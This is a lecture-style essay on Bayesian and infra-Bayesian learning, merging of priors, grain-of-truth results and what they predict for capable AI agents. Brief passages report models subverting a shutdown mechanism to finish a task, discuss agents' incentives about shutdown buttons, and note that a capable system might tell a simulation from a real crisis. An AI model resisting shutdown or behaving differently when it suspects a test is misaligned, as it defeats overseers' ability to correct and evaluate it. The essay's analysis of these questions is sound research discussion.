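The lecture simulates a sceptic who expects a coin to land heads 11% of the time and an optimist who expects 89%. Their priors are Beta(1, 8) and Beta(8, 1), and the coin really lands heads 65% of the time. After 600 tosses, their estimates for the next toss are about 63.5% and 64.7%. They still disagree more about the long run, and the largest gap between their probabilities for any future event has fallen only from 0.99 to 0.23. Halving that gap would take about four times as many tosses.

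The theorem doesn't cover this coin. Both priors are spread over every possible share of heads, so both give zero probability to the share settling at exactly 65%. A different theorem guarantees that the two people will agree, and Lehrer and Smorodinsky's *Compatible Measures and Merging* (1996) studies a weaker kind of convergence that can occur without Blackwell and Dubins's condition. But some condition is necessary for agreement. If one person is certain that the coin lands heads 40% of the time and another is certain that it's 60%, they will disagree forever, although neither will ever see a toss that they thought impossible.

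### Becoming sure of something false

Suppose a learner considers only two hypotheses about a machine, that 20% of its parts are sound and that 70% are, and gives each a credence of one half. In fact, 50% are sound. Each time the learner sees one sound part and one faulty part, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds in favour of the 70% hypothesis by

(0.7 × 0.3) / (0.2 × 0.8) = 1.3125.

After 100 parts, 50 of them sound, the odds are about 800,000 to one. The learner will now pay up to $70 for a ticket that pays $100 if the next part is sound. The ticket is worth only $50, and further evidence will make the learner even more willing to overpay.

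A statistician looking at the same data would see that something was wrong, because if 70% of parts were sound, the chance of finding 50 or fewer in 100 would be below one in 10,000. But Bayes' rule only compares the listed hypotheses with each other. It favours the 70% hypothesis because the other one fits even worse.

A flat prior over every possible share would have avoided this mistake, but it wouldn't help if the machine alternated between making sound and faulty parts. A learner who assumed that the parts were independent would become more and more certain that each had an even chance of being sound, while anyone who noticed the pattern could predict every part. Learning theorists use the term "realizability" for the assumption that the truth is among the learner's hypotheses, and even a very wide prior can fail to meet that assumption.

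### A grain of truth

In a repeated game, each player's hypotheses are the strategies that the others might be using. Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, considered a game that the same players repeat forever. Each player knows their own payoffs, starts with credences about the others' strategies, and plays a best reply to those credences. If each player gives some positive probability, however small, to the strategies the others are actually using, they will learn to predict one another and come to play something close to a Nash equilibrium. Kalai and Lehrer called this positive probability a grain of truth.

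Small lists of strategies can meet the condition. In *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) give the example of a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which players consider only strategies that cooperate until some chosen round or until the other player defects, and then defect for ever. Once either player has defected, every strategy on this list keeps defecting, so the best reply is to do the same. The best reply to any beliefs about the list is therefore also on the list. Two such players end up either cooperating for ever or defecting for ever.

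The condition fails if we add tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. A player may then do best by defecting and later trying to cooperate again, in case the other player forgives, but no strategy on the list does this. If we add that strategy, the best reply may change again. The grain of truth problem is to find a large class of strategies that contains the best replies to beliefs about that class.

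Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, showed how hard this can be with a game of matching pennies. Two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they don't. The prizes are things like ice cream and milk shakes, so neither player knows how much the other values each result. Suppose each assumes that the other is tossing a biased coin, and estimates the bias from past rounds. In almost every round, this estimate will make one side slightly better to show than the other, and a rational player will always choose the better side. So neither is tossing a coin, and neither player's real strategy is among the hypotheses the other considers. Both become more and more confident that they face a biased coin, although the record of past rounds completely determines what the other will do.

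An outside observer might not notice the mistake, because the players' average behaviour can still approach the equilibrium. Foster and Young proved that more sophisticated learning doesn't solve the problem. If each player's payoffs are drawn from a continuous range and known only to that player, then with probability one at least one player never learns to predict the other. A player who predicts that the opponent will show heads will respond to it, and an opponent who predicts that response will no longer show heads. Both can predict correctly only if at least one chooses at random, and a rational player does that only when heads and tails have exactly the same expected payoff.

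### Programs that predict each other

Leike and colleagues note that a Bayesian agent usually needs to be more powerful than the environments it considers. When two equally powerful agents face each other, each one's list of strategies its opponent might use is therefore likely to leave out the opponent's actual strategy, however powerful they are.

A program can try to predict another by running it, but if the other program does the same, each simulates the other simulating it, and neither ever finishes. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, compare this to a scene in *The Princess Bride* in which a man tries to work out which of two cups holds poison by asking himself what the poisoner expects him to think. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, point out that no program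 can correctly predict every other program, because someone could write a program that asks for a prediction of its own output and does the opposite.

Their solution uses a hypothetical device called a reflective oracle. A program can ask the oracle whether a given program prints 1 with probability greater than *p*, even if that program also uses the oracle.

1. If the chance is above *p*, the oracle answers yes.
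2. If the chance is below *p*, it answers no.
3. If the chance is exactly *p*, it may answer at random.

A program could query the oracle on whether the program itself is more likely to print 1 than 0, then print whichever digit the answer implies is less likely. The oracle would be wrong if it always answered yes or always answered no. But if it answers yes half the time, the program prints 1 exactly half the time, and in that case the oracle is allowed to answer at random.

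Leike and colleagues give each agent a list of hypotheses containing every environment that a program with access to the oracle could produce. The list includes every strategy that an ordinary computer could follow. A Bayesian agent with this list can choose between two acts by asking the oracle whether one has a higher expected value than the other. The agent is then a program that uses the oracle, so other agents' lists include it. If the two acts have the same value, the oracle may answer at random, which makes the agent's choice random too. Players can therefore reach the equilibrium in matching pennies without setting out to randomize.

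Wyeth and colleagues, including Leike and Taylor, later wrote that the 2016 paper had not fully stated or proved a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, and they supplied one. Their solution is compatible with Foster and Young's result because it covers only games that a program can compute. Foster and Young allow payoffs to be any number in a range, and almost none of those numbers are computable.

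The solution relies on a reflective oracle, which no program can compute. Leike and colleagues prove that one such oracle is "limit computable", meaning that a program can produce a series of approximations that get arbitrarily close to it. The program guesses answers to a growing list of questions and revises them when they turn out to be inconsistent, but nobody can tell at any stage how close it has come. Leike and colleagues call their solution "purely theoretical", although they hope it will lead to practical methods.

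The agents must also all use the same oracle. This requirement seems to me much like Harsanyi's common prior, because both settle in advance how the agents' expectations about one another fit together.

An agent whose hypotheses include the truth may still fail to learn if it also has to find out what game it is playing. In another example by Leike and colleagues, one player of matching pennies always shows heads, while the other repeats heads, heads, tails. The player who wants a match wins two rounds in three, and either player could win every round by adapting to the other. But each starts with a prior on which departing from its routine would probably mean never winning again, so neither tries. As a remedy, Leike and colleagues propose Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its credences, and acts for a while as if it were true. Agents that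 do this explore enough to end up close to an equilibrium.

### Hypotheses that describe part of the world

Infra-Bayesianism deals with omitted truths by allowing hypotheses that describe only part of the world, so the list need not contain an exact description of it. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, who writes as Diffractor, presented the approach in 2020 in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*. For example, a government might consider the hypothesis that its rival backs down at least 70% of the time, without any account of how the rival decides. This hypothesis can be true even if nobody could write down the rival's whole strategy.

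Such a hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, and the agent judges each policy by the worst-case rule. The agent can also have ordinary credences about which of several such sets is correct. It then takes the worst case within each set and averages the results across sets, weighted by those credences.

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, set out a simple version of the mathematics. Each member of the set consists of a probability distribution μ, a weight λ and an offset *b*, and it gives a payoff *f* the value

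λ × E*_μ*(*f*) + *b*.

A policy's value is the lowest of these values. At the start, the weights can all be 1 and the offsets 0, which gives the worst-case rule. When the agent learns something, it does three things to each member of the set.

1. It removes the outcomes that the news has ruled out from the distribution, without scaling up the rest.
2. It adds to the offset what the agent expected to gain from those outcomes, which is their payoffs multiplied by their probabilities and by λ.
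3. It rescales the whole set so that a certain payoff of 0 is still worth 0 and a certain payoff of 1 is still worth 1.

Ellsberg's three-colour urn shows the effect of the offsets. Suppose that yellow pays $100 whichever bet the chooser makes, and that $100 has a utility of 1. With ordinary updating, as before, she plans to bet on black but switches to red when she hears that the ball isn't yellow. Each member of the set now gets an offset equal to its probability of yellow, which is 2/3 if there are no black balls and 0 if there are 60.

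| After hearing that the ball isn't yellow | 60 balls are black | No balls are black | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red, ordinary updating | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Black, ordinary updating | 2/3 | 0 | 0 |
| Red, with offsets | 1/3 + 0 | 1/3 + 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Black, with offsets | 2/3 + 0 | 0 + 2/3 | 2/3 |

With offsets she still prefers black, as she had planned, and has no reason to avoid hearing the news. But her choice now depends on money she can no longer win, which Savage's followers also object to in Allais's lottery. An infra-Bayesian has to accept this to keep to a plan made under the worst-case rule.

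Infra-Bayesianism weakens the realizability assumption but doesn't remove it. The truth no longer has to match one exact hypothesis, but it must still lie inside one of the sets. If the rival backs down only 40% of the time, the hypothesis that it does so at least 70% of the time is false.

### The trap bandit

Aryal and colleagues built what they describe as the first working infra-Bayesian learning agent and tested it on bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between slot machine arms. When they gave it a single distribution, it behaved exactly like a Bayesian agent.

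In one test, the chance of a reward could change every round, but stayed between 30% and 70% for one arm and between 40% and 80% for the other. The infra-Bayesian agent always chose the second arm, which guaranteed at least a 40% chance. The Bayesian agents in the comparison were certain of one extreme case, and some of them did worse. But Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian with a uniform prior would also have chosen the second arm.

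The set of distributions can also depend on the agent's own policy, which matters when others predict what it will do. In a version of Newcomb's problem, the agent could take a closed box, or take that box and another containing $1. A predictor had put $10 in the closed box if it expected the agent to leave the $1. The agent left the $1 when the predictor's accuracy was above 55%, where leaving it pays more on average. The agent knew the payoffs and accuracy from the start, so it had nothing to learn.

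The trap bandit did involve learning. One arm gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agents didn't know which was which. In risky worlds, but not safe ones, the 0.7 arm was also a trap that occasionally lost the agent 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent had ordinary credences about which arm was which, but none about whether the world was safe or risky. Aryal and colleagues measured each agent's regret, which is how far its expected reward fell short of what it could have had with full knowledge of the world.

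| Share of worlds that were risky | Agent | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, 99% prior on a risky world | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, 1% prior on a risky world | 609.6 | 960 |
| 99% | Bayesian using Thompson sampling, 1% prior | 595.2 | 950.4 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Bayesian, 1% prior on a risky world | 0.4 | 4.8 |

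The figures are consistent with runs of 100 pulls in which each pull of the trapped arm had a 1% chance of disaster. If so, each such pull added 9.6 to expected regret. The infra-Bayesian agent typically pulled the trapped arm once, while the Bayesian with the 1% prior pulled it more than 60 times. Each pull without a disaster misled the Bayesian by lowering its credence in a risky world, and sixty of them would have lowered it from 1% to about 0.5%.

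Bayesians can reply that the prior was at fault. Aryal and colleagues call it severely misspecified, and with a correct prior the Bayesian agent did exactly as well as the infra-Bayesian one. Even an incorrect prior could have been good enough. Once an agent knows which arm gives a reward more often, that arm is worth 0.7 in a safe world and −9.3 in a risky one, while the other is always worth 0.3. A Bayesian with a credence of more than 4% in a risky world would therefore avoid the trap. Someone who was unsure whether the world was risky and knew how bad a disaster would be could easily have started above 4%.

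In mostly safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent's caution led it to pull the worse arm almost every time. On these figures, it does better on average than the Bayesian with the 1% prior only if more than about 6% of worlds are risky. A designer choosing between the agents would need some idea of what share of worlds are risky, which is the probability that the infra-Bayesian agent was supposed to do without.

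This is a toy problem with two arms and a handful of hypotheses. It also doesn't test the main argument for infra-Bayesianism, because every agent's hypotheses included both kinds of world. The Bayesian agent had given the truth too little credence, and one disaster was enough to correct that.

The infra-Bayesian agent's success also depended on which dangers its designers had listed. Suppose they had added a third kind of world, in which the trap was on the arm that paid less often. That arm's worst case would then have been −9.7 a pull, against −9.3 for the other arm. An agent that compared the arms by their worst cases would have chosen the one that paid more often, which was the trap in the experiment's risky worlds.

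## What each view predicts of capable AI agents

The designers of the infra-Bayesian agent for the trap bandit chose its decision rule. Nobody chooses one for a large language model, an AI system that learns to produce text from an enormous amount of it. The model develops its way of choosing during training, and its developers find out afterwards what it is like. The two sides of the dispute over Knightian uncertainty can therefore make conflicting predictions about whether a very capable AI system will act as if it had a probability for everything, including what a rival system will do.

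### The Bayesian prediction

Many Bayesians expect that it will. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro gave an early version of the argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He expected self-improving systems to make their preferences consistent because inconsistent preferences waste resources. The steps of the argument are as follows.

1. If an agent's choices don't fit one set of credences and one scale of utilities, others can exploit it, by leading it through a series of trades that leaves it worse off whatever happens.
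2. Training, or competition with other agents, removes behaviour that others can exploit.
3. Capable agents will therefore act as if each had a single prior.
4. Capable agents also gather more evidence, which brings different priors together, so they will disagree less and get into fewer conflicts by mistake.

### Exploiting an agent without a single prior

The first step is false as it stands. No opponent can make a Dutch book against the adviser who sets separate buying and selling prices for war tickets. Someone with gaps in her preferences can avoid a loss by remembering what she has given up. Worst-case choosers take the sure $5 in Elga's pair of bets. The philosopher Elliott Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), which applies this point to AI, argues that no theorem shows that an agent must either maximize expected utility or pursue a course that is certain to do worse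 than another available one. Savage's theorem, for example, assumes that the agent can rank every pair of acts.

A rival could still make money from some agents that choose by the worst case. The manufacturer who pays $10 not to see how a coin landed ends up $10 poorer than if he had looked and kept his ticket, whichever way the coin fell. A rival that noticed an AI system doing this could charge it repeatedly. But the system can avoid this without a single prior by keeping to its original plan, as an infra-Bayesian agent does.

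John Wentworth and David Lorell made a subtler argument for the Bayesian side in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023). They argued that an agent with gaps in its preferences has a reason to fill them, because it can gain by committing itself in advance. Elga's bets can illustrate this. Suppose an agent's credence in a claim runs from 0.2 to 0.7, and a coin toss will decide which of the two bets it is offered. By Bewley's rule it refuses either one, since bet A could have an expected value of −$2.50 and bet B of −$5. Now suppose it can commit before the toss to accept whichever bet comes up. If the claim has probability *p*, the commitment is worth

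½ × (15 − 25*p*) + ½ × (25*p* − 10) = 2.5,

which is $2.50 whatever *p* is. The agent should commit, and afterwards it will behave just like a Bayesian with a credence somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6.

An agent might choose a whole policy at the start and reject any policy that another one beats under every distribution in its set. A theorem that the statistician Abraham Wald proved in the 1940s implies, under some technical conditions, that this agent's policy is the best one for some single prior. I think this is the strongest version of the first step that anyone can defend, and it is a substantial result. But the agent has to foresee all the choices that its policy will cover, which Savage thought possible only in a small world. The theorem also allows the prior to change from one problem to the next. For example, a worst-case agent whose probabilities for a claim range from 0.2 to 0.7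 will act as if the probability were 0.2 when someone sells it a ticket that pays if the claim is true, and 0.7 when the ticket pays if the claim is false.

### What training removes

Training can remove only the losses that occur during training, and developers don't train their systems on cycles of trades. In a market, an exploiter has to know the agent's preferences and offer it several bets in a row, and the agent can decline any of them. Dealers make a living by quoting one price to buy and a higher price to sell, and declining to trade at prices in between.

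Developers often train language models on human preferences. They show people two answers to the same request, ask which is better, and train a second program, called a reward model, to give higher scores to the preferred answers. Then they adjust the language model until its answers score well. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, point out that the people comparing answers usually have to pick one even if they find the two incomparable.

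Suppose a rater can't rank a tactful answer against a frank one, and picks each about half the time. The developers then correct a small slip in the frank answer. She prefers the corrected version to the original, but still can't rank it against the tactful one. No scores can match all her choices, because the tactful answer would have to score the same as both frank ones, yet the corrected one must score higher than the original. The reward model still scores every answer. It ranks them all because any two scores can be compared, not because an incomplete ranking could be exploited. Benavoli and colleagues prove that such a rater will look irrational to a system that learns from her choices.

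There is some evidence of how training has changed language models. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, put sixteen questions from experiments on people to twelve models that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta released between 2022 and 2024. Larger and newer models did better on the ten questions that tested beliefs. Gemini 1.0 Pro answered two correctly, the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash five, and Gemini 1.5 Pro all ten. On the six questions that tested preferences, larger and newer models did worse, more often giving the typical human answer, which conflicts with expected utility. Claude 2 mostly gave that answer on one question, Claude 3 Haiku on three and Claude 3 Opus on four.

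Bini and colleagues conjecture that training on human feedback is partly responsible. If they are right, developers' usual methods made these models better at estimating probabilities and, over the same years, worse at maximizing expected utility. Omohundro's argument suggests that both should have improved.

Developers may also want a system to break Savage's conditions. Thornley has shown that an agent that prefers its shutdown button unpressed will try to prevent anyone from pressing it, that one that prefers it pressed will try to get it pressed, and that an agent discriminating enough to be useful will often have one of these preferences. He has proposed training agents to have no preference between shutting down sooner and later, which deliberately leaves their preferences incomplete. Benavoli and colleagues instead give the shutdown instruction absolute priority over the task, so that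 no amount of success at the task can make up for disobeying it. That violates the condition that lets Savage measure every consequence on one scale. If either method works, some very capable agents will lack Savage's kind of preferences by design.

### Two agents, two priors

Even if the first three steps were right, the fourth wouldn't follow. Savage's conditions give each agent its own prior, and two coherent agents can disagree to any degree. In *Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment* (2020), Jesse Clifton, who thinks most people already accept imprecise probabilities, considered several developers who each release an AI system to act on their behalf among the others' systems. Nothing ensures that developers who work separately will end up with compatible priors, so Clifton thought they might have to coordinate before release.

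Competition between developers could drive their systems' priors apart. In Fearon's bargaining model, with a prize worth 1 and a war that costs each side 0.1, two systems that both give A a 0.55 chance of winning can agree on any share for A from 0.45 to 0.65. Suppose A's developer builds a system that puts the chance at 0.70, and B's system knows this. A will accept nothing below 0.60, so any settlement gives it between 0.60 and 0.65, and A's developer gains from its system's overconfidence. But if B's developer does the same, and B puts A's chance at 0.40, B will let A have no more than 0.50, and the two fight. Both systems choose coherently throughout, but their developers are in a game of chicken over which priors to build.

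A Bayesian can reply that AI systems have more in common than most rivals do. Developers train them on much the same text, and two copies of one model share a prior almost by definition. The point is fair for copies, but models from different companies differed noticeably in tests by Bini and colleagues. Google's Gemini models were 22.9 percentage points less likely than OpenAI's to answer a preference question rationally, and Meta's Llama models were 25 points less likely than OpenAI's to answer a belief question rationally.

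Agents with different priors come to agree when they see the same data and neither has ruled out what actually happens. But two rival AI systems will keep much of their data private, and they may never have faced each other in a crisis.

### The Knightian prediction

A Knightian can agree that AI systems will become very good at estimating probabilities. Actuaries improved on crude death rates by sorting people into finer groups, and a capable system can do the same with far more records. Current systems' forecasting scores have almost caught up with those of superforecasters, as Knight would have predicted for questions that have base rates.

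Bini and colleagues also gave some of the models a chart of 40 past values of a random series and asked them to predict the next ones. The larger models, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro, predicted the next value with almost no bias, while smaller ones expected each movement to last longer than it did. The larger models made the same mistake when they predicted five steps ahead, and people make it too.

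A system without records can sometimes make its own, as when a chess program plays millions of games against itself. But those games are evidence about the program itself, and a rival developer's system may play differently. If the rival is equally capable and also learning, old records of it go out of date as it adapts. On this view, greater capability doesn't help much in a first encounter between equals, because both have improved and neither has a record of the other in its current form.

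One possible exception is that two developers could let each other inspect their systems or run them together in a simulation, which governments can't do with each other's leaders. The agents with a reflective oracle in the last section show how, in theory, programs that reason about each other can form accurate expectations. Inspection of real systems would be much cruder, and a developer would have to trust that the system it examined was the one its rival used.

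*Free Energy Heuristics* (Bogdan, 2026) tested whether more reasoning helps when good evidence is missing. Bogdan wrote questions about one-off future events, invented situations, open-ended dilemmas and strategic uncertainty, and called all of them Knightian. Seven models gave 7,875 answers in total, with written reasoning ranging from none to unlimited. On the Knightian questions, longer reasoning lowered accuracy by an estimated 17.3 percentage points (95% interval 7.7 to 25.5). There was no such drop on comparable questions with definite answers.

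The drop was clear in the medium and large open models. There was weaker evidence of a drop in the two frontier systems, and the two weakest models showed no drop or even a gain. Dilemmas with no settled answer are also hard to score, so the results depend heavily on the marking scheme. Bogdan's theory concerns an agent that is unsure how reliable its own evidence is and represents that uncertainty with a probability distribution over reliability. A Bayesian can accept all of that. The experiment supports the modest claim that thinking for longer doesn't make up for missing evidence.

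### Why asking for help settles nothing

If capable agents keep sets of probabilities, we might expect them to refuse to bet on either side of a question, to give up potential gains for options acceptable under every distribution in the set, to stay on their current course, or to hand the decision to a person. Each behavior can also have an ordinary Bayesian explanation, and handing over the decision is the easiest to misread.

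Suppose an AI system thinks its plan has a 70% chance of being worth 10 to the person it works for and a 30% chance of being worth −20. Acting on the plan is worth 7 − 6 = 1 on average. If the system asks her first and she always judges correctly, she approves the plan only when it is good, so asking is worth 7. If she judges wrongly one time in five, asking is worth 5.6 − 1.2 = 4.4, and the system should still ask. But if it were 99% sure that the plan was good, acting would be worth 9.7 and asking only 7.9, so it would go ahead without asking.

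Benavoli and colleagues prove a general version of this result. A system that helps a fully rational person always has reason to leave her in charge. With a person of limited rationality, the system will defer only if it takes account of its own uncertainty about what she wants. Deference is therefore a sign of uncertainty, whether the system represents that uncertainty with one prior or many. Capability alone does not seem to bring deference. Benavoli and colleagues describe an experiment in which Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from 2025, sometimes subverted a shutdown mechanism to finish a task.

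### Observations that would tell them apart

Better tests compare several choices by the same agent.

| What to observe | Agent with one prior | Agent with a set of probabilities | What else could explain the second result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The most it will pay for a $100 ticket on war, plus the most it will pay for one on peace | About $100 | Less than $100 | It suspects that the seller knows more |
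| Known urn pays $20 and unknown urn pays $21, with one choice for red and one for black | Takes the unknown urn at least once | May take the known urn both times | It distrusts whoever filled the urn, or repeats a familiar answer |
| Free information before a choice | Never pays to avoid it | May pay to avoid it, under the worst-case rule | A rival can see that it looked |
| The same decision from two starting points | Chooses the same act | May stay where it started, under Bewley's rule | Switching is costly |
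| A more capable version with the same records | Prices for war and peace still add up to about $100 | The shortfall remains until new records arrive | Developers trained it to quote consistent prices |

The second test adds a dollar to the unknown urn's prize. Whatever its prior, a Bayesian agent must give at least one colour in that urn a credence of one half or more. For a bet on that colour, the unknown urn offers a bigger prize and at least as good a chance of winning it, so no Bayesian agent that wants more money can choose the known urn for both colours.

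The last test bears most directly on capability. If a shortfall in the prices is only a flaw in the agent's reasoning, a better reasoner with the same data should not show it. If it comes from the lack of records, a better reasoner will still show it, but it should shrink as records accumulate.

The portfolio experiment that Dembo and colleagues analysed, in which people divided money among three assets over many rounds, would also work well for testing AI systems. It has no well-known answer that a system could recall, and the many rounds let an experimenter separate a pattern from noise. An equivalent test for a crisis would be a simulation in which each system states its prices for bets on its rival's next move before making its own move.

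### How language models have chosen

Bini and colleagues included Ellsberg's two-urn question, with a $20 prize, among their preference questions. Each model chose an urn for a bet on red and then an urn for a bet on black, and answered this pair of questions 100 times. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B, released in 2023 and 2024, chose the urn with the known mix of colours for both bets in all 400 responses, whereas people's choices vary more.

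This is weaker evidence of Ellsberg's preference than it looks, because the models couldn't answer that they were indifferent. A model that gave each colour a credence of one half could break both ties by choosing the known urn without violating any of Savage's conditions. The extra dollar would have revealed such tie-breaking. The models' training data also almost certainly included many discussions of Ellsberg's urns, so an answer that never varies may be memorized.

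Small, recent open-weight models give a similar result. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) gave versions of Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Olmo 3 a choice between betting on a red ball from an urn of 25 red and 25 black balls and making the same bet on an urn of 50 balls in an unstated mixture. Most of the models chose the known urn nearly every time. One version of Olmo 3 looked neutral, but its choices mostly followed the order of the options. The sample question asks only about red, so a Bayesian who thought red slightly less likely than black in the unknown urn would give the same answers.

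When the odds were known, though, the smallest Qwen3 model accepted gambles almost exactly when their expected value was higher than the sure payment, provided it could write out its reasoning first. It also took stated probabilities nearly at face value. A model can therefore maximize expected value when the odds are known and still avoid the unknown urn, as Knight's distinction would suggest. But the avoidance wasn't very stable. Tak and colleagues could reduce it in two models by adding a pattern associated with sadness to the model's internal activity, while telling the same Qwen3 model to act sad slightly increased it.

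Tak and colleagues also tested whether models satisfy four conditions for expected utility with known odds, including completeness. Models did so more often when they reasoned first, which supports the Bayesian expectation that better reasoners are more coherent. But the tests were lenient. For two of the conditions, the instructions told the model to maximize its monetary gain, so a good score partly shows that it can follow instructions. For completeness, the researchers asked each question twice, with the options in reverse order, and looked for the same choice. A model can pass by being decisive, and the researchers didn't check whether an answer of "indifferent" was real by improving one option by a dollar. In one printed example, a Qwen3 model asked to choose between $20 and $30 reasoned that it couldn't receive money and concluded that it should say it was indifferent. It is hard to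 know what such a model's choices between urns reveal about its preferences.

Another way to measure coherence is to ask how closely choices follow expected utility. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, assumes that an agent chooses an option with a probability proportional to

exp(α × the option's expected utility).

If α is 0, the agent chooses at random. With two options worth 0.5 and 0.4, it picks the better one 73% of the time when α is 10 and 99% of the time when α is 50. Helzner used the method on two 2024 models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with tasks involving insurance claims and Ellsberg-style urns. The method detected that the setting controlling how random a model's answers are affected α in only two of the four combinations of model and task.

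Helzner says that the method can't test for a dislike of unknown odds, because it assumes that every agent has a single prior. Let *x* be the agent's credence in drawing red from the unknown urn, and let the prize have a utility of 1. The formula gives the chance that the agent picks the known urn as 1/(1 + exp(α(*x* − ½))) for a bet on red and 1/(1 + exp(α(½ − *x*))) for a bet on black. These add up to 1 whatever *x* and α are, so the formula predicts that the agent will pick the known urn half the time, averaged over the two bets. Someone who fitted it to Bini and colleagues' 400 identical responses would conclude that the models couldn't tell the urns apart.

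Explaining the theory to a model doesn't reliably make it follow the theory either. Bini and colleagues told the twelve models to think of themselves as rational investors who use expected utility, which raised the share of rational answers to preference questions by 4.3 percentage points. On three questions with known odds, adding step-by-step instructions for the calculation didn't improve the answers further. Adding a summary of common human mistakes, with a warning to avoid them, lowered the share of rational answers by about 29 points. Savage changed his mind about Allais's lottery when he set it out by ticket, but these models mostly didn't change their answers when the theory was explained to them. They are also several generations old now, so their results don't show how the leading systems of 2026 would respond to an extra dollar on the unknown urn.

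### Conflict by mistake

Greater capability would remove some conflicts on either view. In the ultimatum from Fearon's model, state A thought that fighting would cost B anything from 0 to 0.3, and its best demand carried a one in three chance of war. If better analysis of the same reports narrowed the range to between 0 and 0.2, the chance would fall to one in four. If it narrowed the range to between 0 and 0.1, the risk would vanish, because A would gain too little from a demand that B might reject. In general, A's best demand carries no risk of war if its range for B's cost is no wider than A's own cost of fighting.

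This is encouraging for Bayesians, provided that the evidence is there to analyse. But B would gain by hiding a high cost of fighting, and a more capable B will hide it better. In 1962 Bundy could not have learned from any analysis of the reports on his desk that the Soviet submarines carried nuclear torpedoes. A very good forecaster might still have known how often such surprises occur, and given a higher figure than 1%.

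If each system has its own prior, capability helps them agree on questions where both see the same evidence. Evidence about who would win a war comes mostly from wars, so two excellent reasoners could remain as far apart on that question as the priors their developers gave them, and each could be certain that the other was making a mistake.

If capable agents use sets of probabilities, greater capability narrows those sets where records exist but leaves them wide for a first encounter. How the agents act in a first encounter then depends on their decision rule. Agents that choose the option with the best worst case would readily settle disputes over a prize, but would strike first when striking is the option with a certain result. A developer who thought of such a system as cautious could be badly wrong in the situation where an error would do the most harm.

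Neither view gives a reason to expect that capability alone will end conflicts caused by misjudgment. Both suggest giving the two sides shared evidence before a crisis. Developers could agree to let a third party run their systems against each other in several thousand simulated crises and give both the results. For a Bayesian, the results would bring the two sides' priors closer together, and for a follower of Knight, they would supply the missing group of similar cases. This would work only if the systems behaved in the simulations as they would in a real crisis, and a capable system might be able to tell a simulation from a real crisis.
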